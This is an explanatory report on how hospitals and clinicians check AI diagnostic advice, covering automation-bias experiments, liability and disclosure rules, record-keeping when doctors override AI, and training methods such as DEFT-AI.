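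Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound alone before seeing the AI's answer, and their unassisted accuracy stayed about the same. From the second block onwards, accuracy with the AI was lower than this unassisted baseline. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 had noticed.

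Participants who classified the sounds first scored 52% in the last block, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This weakens the argument for having clinicians make their own assessment first, at least as a way to catch a failing tool. The participants who classified first also became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led these participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

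Wrong answers were not rare in this experiment, so clinicians' boredom from waiting for a mistake can't be the whole problem. However, the decline was unusually fast, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, which may have confused people. The participants' checking still had some value, because they rejected the AI's answer in more than half of the cases when it was wrong every time.

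### An hour of checking a day

Clinicians can easily underestimate how much time checking takes. Suppose a doctor consults an AI tool 20 times a day and spends three minutes checking each answer, or an hour a day in total. If the tool is wrong once in 50 consultations, she gets a wrong answer about every two and a half days, after two and a half hours of checking. If she catches only half of the wrong answers, she spends five hours checking for each one she catches. That time is well spent if the error would have killed someone, but not if it would have led to one unnecessary blood test.

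The checks may also take longer than the tool saves. RheumNow describes a preprint by Johannes Knitza and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed rheumatology cases in 94 seconds on average with an AI tool called Prof. Valmed and in 206 seconds with their usual resources, with almost the same accuracy. The tool would therefore save the doctor about 37 minutes over 20 cases, but with an hour of checks she would spend 23 minutes more than if she had not used it. Skipping the checks is also risky, because physicians who used the tool became more confident and their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

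*Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, an analysis of AI documentation tools, proposes that clinicians have a "finite verification budget". The doctor could spend more of her time on answers that would add or change a treatment. If six of the 20 would, she could check those for three minutes each and read the other 14 for 30 seconds each, for a total of 25 minutes. She would still miss cases in which the AI agreed with her wrong diagnosis, because those answers wouldn't change her plan.

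### Why keep human review?

People who defend human review reply that clinicians know things the AI doesn't. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, which uses diabetes as its example, argues that AI can't currently replace clinicians because they can interpret data and stay aware of the patient's situation. It also notes that patients often want a physician to oversee AI. For example, if the record of the woman with the bladder infection doesn't list her methotrexate, no improvement in the model will help, but someone at the bedside can ask her what she takes.

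Several defenders accept that having a clinician review the AI's output isn't enough. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary on what clinicians need for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The resident looking after the breathless patient at 3 a.m. can reject the AI's diagnosis and order a scan, so she has some authority and a way to intervene. But she has very little time and may not know how often the tool misses clots.

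Critics doubt that hospitals can meet such conditions. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* Viewpoint that human review often amounts to "symbolic reassurance" (summarized in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). Clinicians in many poorer countries see so many patients that it is unrealistic to require someone to be continuously available for review. A useful AI tool could also do the most good in those countries, so forbidding its use without thorough review might leave patients with less care.

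Ezekiel Emanuel's group argued that review can also make a good tool's results worse. The heart-sound experiment showed a mild version of this problem: participants scored about 9 points below the AI in the first block.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a compromise. For now, hospitals and regulators would give clinicians clear, limited oversight duties, supported by training and monitoring. In the long term, they would evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision.

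Limited duties make sense because clinicians and hospitals are good at finding different errors. A hospital that tracks thousands of heart recordings can notice that its software has begun to miss murmurs, while a doctor who hears a few a week may attribute each miss to chance. But the hospital can't tell from its statistics that one patient's medication list is incomplete. It would be reasonable to make the hospital responsible for finding failing tools and the clinician responsible for finding advice that doesn't fit the patient.

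### The Lahore nudge trial

Hospitals could also help clinicians decide which AI answers to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a traffic-light signal that shows how far to trust each AI answer. The signal is a nudge, a small change in how a choice appears that influences people without forbidding anything.

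Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial, which randomly assigned 72 physicians to see AI recommendations with or without the nudge. According to its registry entry, every physician needed at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT or a similar model, including practice in judging its output. The trial therefore tested what a nudge adds to training. In earlier research, training alone had not been enough to protect physicians from wrong advice.

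Each physician was to work through six written cases in a supervised session of about 75 minutes. For each case, they could choose to open a web page with a recommendation that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced in advance. They couldn't question the model themselves, so differences in prompting skill didn't matter. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations, and the cases came in random order.

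Physicians in the nudge group saw two additional things when they opened a recommendation:

- A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes.
- A percentage and a coloured light rated this particular recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each gave a confidence rating, and the average determined the colour. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. Orange meant an average above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%, and green meant 100%. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

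Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored much the same items as in the trial by Goh and colleagues, from possible diagnoses to next steps. The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

This result is promising because the trial randomised trained physicians and deliberately included errors in the AI's advice. However, the interval is wide, and a gain at its lower end would be too small to matter much. The score also appears to combine all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, physicians improved by about 15 points on those. But some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting good advice more readily. Both would be welcome, but only an improvement on the cases with wrong advice would show that the nudge reduces automation bias.

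The researchers tested the accuracy line and the traffic light only together, so the trial can't show which one worked or whether both are needed. This matters in practice because a line of text takes almost no effort to add, while the light requires three more models to rate every answer.

Other research suggests that an accuracy reminder could either reduce or increase trust in an AI tool. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI, and warnings reduced the AI's influence. But in the heart-sound experiment, a figure of 96% may have made participants trust a failing tool. The wording and the number probably both matter. "Wrong in 1 case in 10" prompts more caution than "90% accurate", and a benchmark score of 98% might be worse than no reminder.

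### When the traffic light is wrong

If a traffic light shows red for a correct recommendation, a doctor may reject good advice or at least waste three minutes. A green light for a wrong recommendation is more dangerous because it reassures her about advice she should doubt.

The Lahore rule makes false green lights less likely, since all three models have to give a rating of 100%. But averaging the ratings can hide a warning from one model. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%. Two models rate a wrong recommendation at 100%, and the third detects the problem and rates it at 75%. The average is about 92%, so the light is orange. If most recommendations are orange, doctors will soon stop paying attention to that colour. A rule that turned the light red whenever any model gave a low rating would catch this error but cause more false alarms.

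Whether a light helps depends on how many wrong answers a doctor would catch without it. In an invented example, ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a doctor would catch five of the ten without the light. Suppose the light turns red for eight of the wrong recommendations and nine of the right ones, and she checks only those 17. If she recognizes every error she checks, she catches eight instead of five. The checks take 51 minutes, compared with five hours for all 100 recommendations. But if the light turns red for only three of the wrong recommendations, she catches at most three errors, fewer than she would have caught without it.

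Seeded errors may make such a light look better than it would be on a ward. The researchers introduced the errors themselves, so the models were rating mistakes that another model might not have made. Natural errors may be harder for them to spot. If ChatGPT misses a rare disease because most medical texts describe it badly, Claude and Gemini may have been trained on the same texts and give the wrong answer a high rating. GPT-5.1 also rated recommendations from its own model family. None of the three models can detect that a medicine is missing from the record.

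A hospital that wants to use a traffic light should therefore first test it on wrong answers found in its own reviews of past consultations. It would need to count how many of those answers turn the light red and compare that number with how many its clinicians caught by themselves.

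## Responsibility, records and telling the patient

Even if clinicians check AI answers carefully, some patients will be harmed because a clinician accepted wrong advice or rejected good advice. Many policies address this in a single sentence that makes the clinician responsible in both cases. Under WMed's policy, clinicians "remain fully accountable for all clinical decisions, recommendations, and documentation", whether or not they used AI.

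### What the responsibility clause is for

The clause's legal function is to settle who is responsible for harm. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the bladder infection had prescribed trimethoprim on the AI's advice, and the combination with methotrexate had damaged the patient's bone marrow. Under the clause, the doctor couldn't excuse herself by saying the AI had recommended the drug.

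In theory, the clause also makes doctors check more carefully, because they know they will answer for mistakes. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a paper on software that helps plan radiation treatment, lists an emphasis on human accountability among the possible ways to prevent automation bias.

A hospital might have good legal reasons to keep a clause even if it has no effect on how carefully anyone checks. The clause's legal effect is still limited, because a patient who sues has not agreed to the hospital's policy. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024) predicts that courts will settle most questions of liability.

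### An experiment with four responsibility statements

Liu and Wu reported a direct test of the psychological function in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (July 2026). They recruited licensed Chinese physicians through an online research platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. After excluding nine who failed attention checks, they analysed data from 96 physicians, 24 in each group.

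Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. They could revise their own diagnosis only if the two differed.

One group of physicians read nothing about responsibility. Another read that the physician alone was responsible for the final diagnosis, and a third read that the physician and the AI shared responsibility equally. In the last group, whenever the physician and the AI disagreed, a prompt told the physician to verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision.

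| Responsibility statement | Final diagnoses correct | Reported calibration (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally with AI | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Prompt at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The statement of full responsibility, the closest to WMed's clause, made almost no difference to accuracy. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9 points worse to 9.8 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Physicians who read no statement may also have assumed that they were fully responsible, as doctors usually are, in which case those who read the statement learned nothing new from it.

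Telling physicians that they shared responsibility with the AI may have made them less accurate. Their accuracy was 9.6 points lower than with no statement about responsibility, which was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and 10 points lower than with a statement giving them full responsibility (p = 0.047). Liu and Wu suggest that physicians left some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Hospitals should still be wary of telling staff that the AI is an equal partner in a diagnosis.

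The prompt at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Each group gave 240 final diagnoses, of which about 172 were correct with the prompt and about 142 with no statement.

### Where the gain came from

Liu and Wu did not deliberately add errors to GPT-5.2's answers, and they do not report how often it was right. It was probably right on most of the examination questions. If it was right on 90% of them, a physician who accepted every answer would have scored 90%, far above the prompt group's 71.7%. As in the Lahore nudge trial, the gain could therefore have come from physicians accepting more good advice rather than rejecting more bad advice.

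Physicians who saw the prompt agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those who read no statement. So did physicians who shared responsibility with the AI, and the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. If the advice was mostly right, changing diagnoses more often should have helped both groups, but the prompt group had the highest accuracy and the shared-responsibility group had the lowest. The prompt may have helped physicians choose when to change their diagnoses.

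Another possible explanation is that the prompt group had extra information. Liu and Wu write that the groups differed only in how they allocated responsibility. But according to the registered protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, physicians in the prompt group also saw the AI's confidence level. If they did, some or all of the gain could have come from seeing it, much as the traffic light in the Lahore trial might have helped physicians without any mention of responsibility.

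The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew which statement they had read, and they had little time to verify anything. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's registry entry, lists the session as about ten minutes long. That leaves less than a minute for each case, including reading the AI's reasons and making any revision.

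The registry entry also dates from June 2026, months after the trial ended. Liu and Wu say they preregistered their plan on another site before collecting data, and the journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low. But the registry lists the first enrolment on 1 December 2025, before ethics approval on 27 December. This may be a clerical error, but it makes the order of events harder to confirm.

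Like KHI's rule on disagreements, the prompt also does nothing when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

### A calibration figure that doesn't fit

Calibration here means how closely physicians' confidence matched their correctness. Liu and Wu rescaled each confidence rating to a 0–1 scale, scored each final diagnosis as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and took the absolute difference between the two. The prompt group's figure of 0.040, which would indicate excellent calibration, is hard to reconcile with this definition.

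Physicians who were fully confident in every answer would score 0 on each right answer and 1 on each wrong one. At 71.7% accuracy, they would average 0.283, and lowering their confidence uniformly would only raise that average. To get down to 0.040, they would need to give almost the highest rating whenever they were right and almost the lowest whenever they were wrong. Over ten cases, their ratings could be off by a total of only about two and a half steps on the seven-point scale. Physicians who could identify their own wrong answers that well would presumably have changed more of them. The control group's score has the same problem, since full confidence throughout would give 0.408 and the paper reports 0.150.

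The researchers may instead have compared each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy. That would make the figures plausible but less useful, because appropriate reliance depends on knowing which answers to doubt. A physician whose confidence averaged 70% and who got seven cases out of ten right would have a perfect score, even if she had no idea which three were wrong. Until someone recalculates the figures, the accuracy results are the more reliable part of the study.

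### Accountable pilots and students

Researchers began testing accountability as a remedy for automation bias long before chatbots, mostly in aviation and military tasks. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

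A hospital can't conclude from this that it should make clinicians feel accountable. The researchers made the second comparison after the experiment and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Pilots who were already careful may be more likely to feel responsible for what the automation does.

Results with students are more favourable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as another study in which accountability improved performance. Wilkins also cautions that most research on accountability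 is about people dealing with other people, so it may not carry over to automation.

In experiments, accountability usually means that participants expect to justify their decisions to someone. A doctor who signs a policy in her first week and never hears about it again has no such expectation. If accountability affects her decisions at all, the effect seems more likely to come from a colleague who asks about a few of her consultations each month than from a policy sentence saying she is fully responsible. The monthly review in the earlier protocol would provide those questions, though nobody has tested whether it makes clinicians more careful.

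### Who should answer for a mistake

The usual argument for holding the clinician responsible is that she made the decision. She saw the patient, could have ordered another test and was free to reject the AI tool's advice. The patient can also question her more easily than a software company. The AMA accepts much of this argument. It says that physicians are ultimately responsible for choosing and using medical products appropriately, and that a doctor who claims not to have understood an AI system will probably weaken her defence.

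Critics reply that a doctor often can't know what is wrong with a tool. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors*, the management researcher Shefali Patil argues that AI is shifting liability onto physicians, who must perfectly interpret a technology that even its makers can't fully explain. She and her co-authors call this a "no-win" position because physicians have to rely on tools they may not understand and still bear all the blame.

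The AMA's policy would place liability on whoever is best able to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. Under the policy, developers of systems that act autonomously should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. The same principle supports the division of work suggested earlier, in which the hospital finds failing tools and the clinician finds advice that doesn't fit the patient.

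A hospital could write this division into its policy:

- The treating clinician is responsible for the decision about the patient, including whether the AI's advice fits the patient's history, examination and test results.
- The hospital is responsible for choosing the tool, testing it, monitoring its errors and telling clinicians about known weaknesses.
- A clinician who follows this policy and reports a suspected AI error will not face discipline for the error alone.

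This wording leaves out the claim that the AI shares clinicians' responsibility for the diagnosis, a claim that may have done harm in Liu and Wu's experiment. A court could still divide the blame differently.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* takes the criticism further, arguing that hospitals can reduce automation bias but can't reliably remove it, and that heavy workloads and time pressure make it more likely. On that view, some doctors will follow wrong advice however conscientious they are. Under no-fault compensation, an injured patient is paid without having to prove negligence.

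Under a no-fault scheme, doctors might take less care because they wouldn't fear a lawsuit. The loss might be small, since the evidence that a statement of responsibility makes doctors more careful with AI is weak. But a real lawsuit is far more frightening than a sentence in an online experiment, and these studies can't show how much that fear matters. In any case, a no-fault scheme would need legislation, and a hospital has to write its policy under existing law.

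### Legal duties in Texas and under federal rules

Texas passed two laws in 2025 that require clinicians to tell patients about AI. Senate Bill 1188 took effect on September 1, 2025, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. A practitioner may use AI for diagnosis only if she acts within her licence and no other law prohibits that use. The Texas Legislature's text also requires her to review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards and to disclose the use of AI to her patients. House Bill 149 requires health care providers to inform patients or their guardians about AI. Violations of Senate Bill 1188 can bring financial penalties, and repeat offenders can lose their licence, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

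As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* would have required practitioners to review all information they obtained through AI. The enacted version covers only records. If a doctor read a chatbot's diagnosis on her phone, believed it and typed her own note, the original wording would have required her to review the diagnosis. Under the final wording, she could argue that she created the record herself and had nothing to review. The law clearly covers an AI scribe's draft, but it may not cover a chatbot's wrong diagnosis.

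The duty to disclose is also vague. According to Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, it covers recommendations on diagnosis or treatment that are based on a patient's medical records, but the law does not specify how to disclose. The duty plainly applies when a doctor pastes a patient's results into an approved tool. It is less clear whether she must disclose a general question prompted by one patient, such as how often a test for streptococcal pneumonia gives a false positive.

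The AMA report also describes a federal rule, as it stood in November 2024, that requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discrimination by clinical algorithms, such as formulas that adjust for race. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but opposed creating new liability for physicians. The rule gives hospitals a reason to test tools on different groups of patients, but it doesn't address doctors who accept a tool's wrong answer.

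From 2025, the other rule required companies that sell patient record software to give users certain information about the predictive tools they supply, including whether a tool uses demographic data. The rule doesn't cover tools that clinicians access through the internet or their phones, so a doctor may get less information about a chatbot on her phone than about her hospital's sepsis alert. The AMA warns that relying on a tool without such information will probably increase a physician's risk of liability.

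### What to tell the patient

Telling a patient about AI is different from asking for consent. The AMA uses "disclosure" for telling physicians or patients about AI that directly affects medical decisions at the point of care. It does not want disclosure to become like informed consent, which can involve paperwork, complex legal language and delays. WMed requires disclosure when AI "meaningfully" contributes to a patient-facing decision, but leaves clinicians to judge what is meaningful.

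Some participants in the AMA's debate worried that disclosure would burden hospitals and damage patients' relationships with their doctors. In the German experiments on imagined eye appointments, people trusted the doctor slightly less when the AI suggested a diagnosis, which suggests the second concern has some basis. But the AMA's ethics code requires physicians to tell patients about tools that influence their care, and patients may lose more trust if they find out later than if their doctor tells them.

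Patients learn very little from a line in an admission form that the hospital "may use AI". A doctor could instead say, "I asked an AI program what else might cause this. It suggested a blood clot, so I'd like to do a scan." This takes a few seconds and gives the patient a chance to correct a fact or mention something they left out. It won't by itself stop a doctor from accepting bad advice, because most patients can't judge the AI's answer any better than the doctor can.

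### Overriding advice that proves right

Disclosure and record-keeping become harder when the doctor rejects the AI's advice. A 29-year-old man comes to the emergency department with a day of pain around his navel. He has diarrhoea, and so does his flatmate. He has no fever and his belly is soft. The doctor writes down "stomach infection" and consults the hospital's AI tool, which suggests early appendicitis and recommends a CT scan. She thinks an infection is much more likely and doesn't want to expose a young man to radiation without a better reason, so she sends him home. Thirty-six hours later he returns with a burst appendix.

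The AI was right, but the doctor's decision may still have been reasonable. Early appendicitis can look like a stomach infection, and scanning everyone with these symptoms would mean many unnecessary scans. To judge the decision fairly, we need to know what she knew at the time, so the record matters. She could have written: "AI suggested early appendicitis, advised CT. No fever, belly soft, flatmate also ill. Home. Return at once if pain moves to lower right, worsens, or fever starts."

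The last sentence is the most valuable part for the patient, provided the doctor also says it to him. If she tells him that the AI raised appendicitis and why she disagrees, he knows what to watch for and may come back a day earlier. He may also ask for the scan, and they can discuss its risks. When he returns, the next doctor can see that appendicitis had already been considered and doesn't have to start from "stomach infection".

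The record could help the doctor by showing that she considered the advice and had reasons for rejecting it, but it could also hurt her by proving that she had a warning. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, from a company that runs an online network for physicians, points out that a doctor could be liable for relying too much on wrong advice, and that ignoring a correct warning could fail to meet the standard of care.

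An experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, summarized by HealthExec, offers some evidence of how jurors might react. They asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's treatment advice. Accepting advice to provide standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to provide nonstandard care gave no similar protection. The doctor would therefore probably have been safer accepting the advice if a scan was standard care for a patient like this one.

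If she leaves the disagreement out of the record and the hospital's tool keeps a log, the log will show the AI's warning without her reasons. She may not recall those reasons accurately later. The pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so a doctor could honestly misremember what she found when she pressed on the patient's belly.

One override that ended badly gives a hospital little evidence about whether doctors should override the AI less often. Suppose that in a year the tool recommends a scan for 60 patients whom doctors believe have a stomach infection. The doctors override it in 50 cases, and two of those patients turn out to have appendicitis. The other 48 avoid a scan they didn't need. Without a record of every disagreement, the hospital would hear only about the two burst appendixes. A full record lets it decide whether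 avoiding 48 scans justifies two delayed diagnoses, or whether a blood test or a second examination the next day would have caught both. The hospital would also need to follow up patients who went to another hospital.

The hospital should ask for the same short note when a doctor changes her plan because of the AI as when she rejects its advice, so that rejecting advice is no more work than accepting it. Punishing every override that proves wrong would also push doctors towards accepting advice, because a doctor who ordered an unnecessary scan on the AI's advice would rarely have to answer for it.

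## How clinicians are taught to use AI

Some courses explain how AI works in general, and others explain one product. Neither kind necessarily includes practice in the steps that a hospital's AI protocol requires. A resident may pass a quiz on the protocol and still open the chatbot first at 3 a.m. because she has never practised those steps.

### Literacy, tools and protocols

General AI literacy covers what AI tools can do, how they fail and how to judge their output. A typical lesson might explain that a chatbot can invent a reference, or sound certain when its answer is unreliable. This knowledge mainly supports acceptable-use rules. A nurse who knows that a public chatbot sends her text to an outside company has a reason not to paste a patient's chart into it. Literacy also gives clinicians a reason to check the chatbot's answers, but it doesn't give them practice in doing so.

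Training on a specific tool teaches clinicians, for example, which data a hospital's sepsis alert uses, which patients it tends to miss and whom to call when it fails. This helps them follow the rules on when to consult the tool and how to check it. A doctor who knows that the alert depends on blood results won't be reassured by the lack of an alert while those results are pending.

In protocol practice, clinicians work through cases and carry out the required steps while someone watches. They rehearse writing down their own view first, looking for a finding that contradicts the AI, calling a senior doctor and recording what they did.

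*AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, separates general AI literacy and knowledge of AI in dentistry from "AI critical appraisal", which means judging a particular output against the evidence, professional guidelines and the clinician's own reasoning. It describes critical appraisal as the most direct protection against learning the AI's mistakes. That seems right for the resident with the breathless patient, who would have gained more from practising one search for evidence against sepsis than from a lecture on language models. But she can compare an answer with her own reasoning only if she has learned to diagnose without the AI.

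### From a rule to a pass mark

A course can more easily test whether clinicians follow the rule "record your own diagnosis first" than whether they "understand the importance of independent judgement". The following example is for residents who work on the wards.

| Part of the lesson | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | When a patient gets worse, the resident writes down the likeliest diagnosis, the most dangerous alternative and the next action before asking the AI. |
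| Exercise | Eight simulated cases of ten minutes each, with a practice copy of the patient record and the hospital's AI tool. In one case, an alert is already on the screen. In another, the patient needs the emergency team immediately. |
| Observed behaviour | The assessor compares the time of the resident's entry with the time of her first question, and reads the question to see whether it names a diagnosis. |
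| Pass criterion | A complete entry before the question in at least seven cases, no diagnosis in any first question, "alert seen first" in the alert case, and a call to the emergency team before any typing in the emergency. |

A resident can pass the exercise with a wrong diagnosis, because it tests whether she commits to a view before asking the AI. Her teachers would have to assess her diagnostic skill separately. She could also pass by typing "infection; clot; blood tests" for every patient, so the assessor should pick two of her cases at random and ask which findings led her to each diagnosis.

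*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical* describes a similar exercise with an AI scribe at one US medical school. All 104 first-year students wrote their own note after examining a simulated patient. Later, 47 of them reread their note alongside one the scribe had produced and took from it whatever they thought necessary. By comparing a student's original and revised notes, a teacher can see exactly what the student accepted from the AI. The students' original notes already had median scores between 81 and 100 out of 100 on the ten elements, which left little room for the AI to improve them.

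### What existing courses contain

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI give few details of the role-specific training they recommend. At a minimum, hospitals should define and document how users will get this training and each tool's documentation. Staff should also know where to find the hospital's AI policies. Hospitals decide which tools need training before launch and which need regular refreshers. The guidance doesn't specify a number of hours or recommend that anyone watch clinicians use a tool, so a manual and a short online module could be enough to meet it.

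Physicians in the Lahore nudge trial received at least ten hours of training, far more than a short module could provide. Even ten hours may include little protocol practice if most of the time is spent on writing good questions.

*Foundations of AI in Clinical Education* (Chang and Day, 2025), a course for clinicians who teach at UMass Chan Medical School, covers basic terms, prompting, ethical problems and the supervision of trainees who use AI. Participants also plan one use of AI in their own teaching within three months. Nine of the 35 slides are about prompting, and one piece of advice is to give the chatbot as much relevant information as possible. This is good advice for the course's example, writing a practice case about sepsis. But a doctor who applied it to a real patient might include her own diagnosis, and the AI might just repeat it.

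Training can also conflict with a hospital's policy. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology's *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026) is a handout for doctors who supervise specialist trainees. It matches AI tools to the skills that trainees need, such as OpenEvidence for patient care and NotebookLM for making flashcards, and describes "temporary chat" features as a way to maintain privacy. Under KHI's template, however, a trainee couldn't use a personal ChatGPT account for a clinical decision, even in a temporary chat.

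Other educators have published lists of skills that trainees should acquire. *From authoring to editing* proposes four areas of competence for reviewing notes written by AI scribes. One is error detection, in which students learn to find and correct factual mistakes, omissions, invented details and statements attributed to the wrong person. They start before their clinical placements, by reviewing the AI's note after a simulated appointment, and apply the skill during the placements. Adapting this training to AI consultation would take some work, because students can't check an unfamiliar diagnosis against memory, as they can a note of an appointment.

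Many medical students use AI without any formal teaching about it. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a guide for hospital doctors who teach, cites a 2026 national survey in which 88.7% of US medical students used ChatGPT but only 31.6% reported any formal teaching about AI. Ochsner warns that residents whose teachers never show them how to use AI will use it "badly — and privately". WMed says supervising clinicians should ensure that learners know which uses are appropriate, use AI openly themselves and adjust their oversight to the learner's level.

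### The European duty to support AI literacy

Hospitals in the European Union have a legal duty to teach staff about AI, but lawmakers weakened it in 2026. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) describes the change. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 February 2025, originally required organisations that provide or use AI to do their best to make the people who operate it for them sufficiently AI-literate. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026.

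*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up version of the law. Under the new article, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

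A hospital therefore doesn't break the rule merely because one of its doctors knows very little about AI. It still has to consider what its staff already know, where they will use the systems and which people the systems will affect, so it would be hard to defend giving the billing office and the intensive care unit the same course. But the Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. A hospital could plausibly meet that definition with general teaching and instruction on its tools, without having clinicians practise a consultation protocol.

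### Teaching at the bedside with DEFT-AI

Raja-Elie Abdulnour, the intensive care physician who asked OpenEvidence about a possible false positive, has also proposed a method for supervising trainees who use AI. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) call on supervisors to teach critical thinking explicitly. Their method is called DEFT-AI, after its steps: diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use.

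*Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the article, describes the moments that need this much discussion. In these, a tool gives a judgement whose origin the user can't trace, so anyone who accepts it has to take it on trust. Looking up a drug's usual dose needs less discussion.

Suppose a resident presents a 38-year-old woman with tiredness and thinning hair. Her blood tests show the pattern of an overactive thyroid. The resident says that the AI tool suggested Graves' disease, an immune disorder that overstimulates the thyroid, and recommended a drug to suppress it. The supervisor could take her through the steps as follows:

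1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what the resident thought before she opened the tool and what she typed. She had no diagnosis of her own. She entered the blood results and asked what was causing the patient's overactive thyroid, so her question already assumed that the thyroid was overactive.
2. **Evidence.** The supervisor asks what supports the diagnosis, what contradicts it and how the resident verified it. She opened the guideline that the AI cited, and it does recommend the drug for Graves' disease. But the patient's pulse is 68, her hands are steady and her weight hasn't changed, which fits poorly with an overactive thyroid.
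3. **Feedback.** The supervisor asks the resident to assess her own work. She realises that she checked the treatment but never questioned the blood tests. The supervisor agrees, and adds that she was right to mention the AI.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor explains that high doses of biotin, a vitamin often sold for hair growth, can distort some thyroid tests. They ask the patient, who takes it every day. They hold off on the drug and arrange to repeat the tests after she has stopped the biotin for several days.
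5. **Recommendation.** The resident may keep using the tool, but she should write down her own view first and ask open questions. For the rest of the month, she will discuss any treatment it suggests with the supervisor before starting it.

AAAAI's version of the method unfortunately omits the fifth step, which changes what the trainee does with her next patient. Chang and Day include this step, asking supervisors to decide whether the trainee should keep using AI for this kind of case, how she should use it differently, and whether she needs direct supervision.

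The supervisor in this example needed to know very little about AI. Chang and Day describe a teacher who is uncomfortable with AI and worries that it "knows" more than she does, and UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) acknowledges that many learners will have more experience with AI than their teachers. Still, the supervisor found the problem by comparing the diagnosis with the patient's pulse, hands and weight. Even a supervisor who had never heard of biotin could have noticed the mismatch and asked for a second test.

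AAAAI also suggests teaching trainees to ask the AI to explain its reasoning. Since explanations have done little to help clinicians reject wrong advice, trainees should also learn to check each claim against the patient, for example by checking whether the patient's heartbeat is rapid when the AI says it is.

Ochsner condenses the method into three questions for ward rounds: what the trainee asked the AI, how she verified the answer and how it changed her thinking. It recommends asking them at every presentation and allows three minutes each time. For 12 patients, that takes 36 minutes, which many teams don't have. A supervisor could instead ask about every patient whose plan the AI changed, plus two others chosen at random. The random checks are needed because a trainee who made the same mistake as the AI would report no change.

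DEFT-AI comes from a review article, and the case for its usefulness still rests on judgement rather than trial results. It also depends on trainees being honest about using AI. If a supervisor treats every question about AI as an admission of wrongdoing, trainees will soon ask fewer of them.

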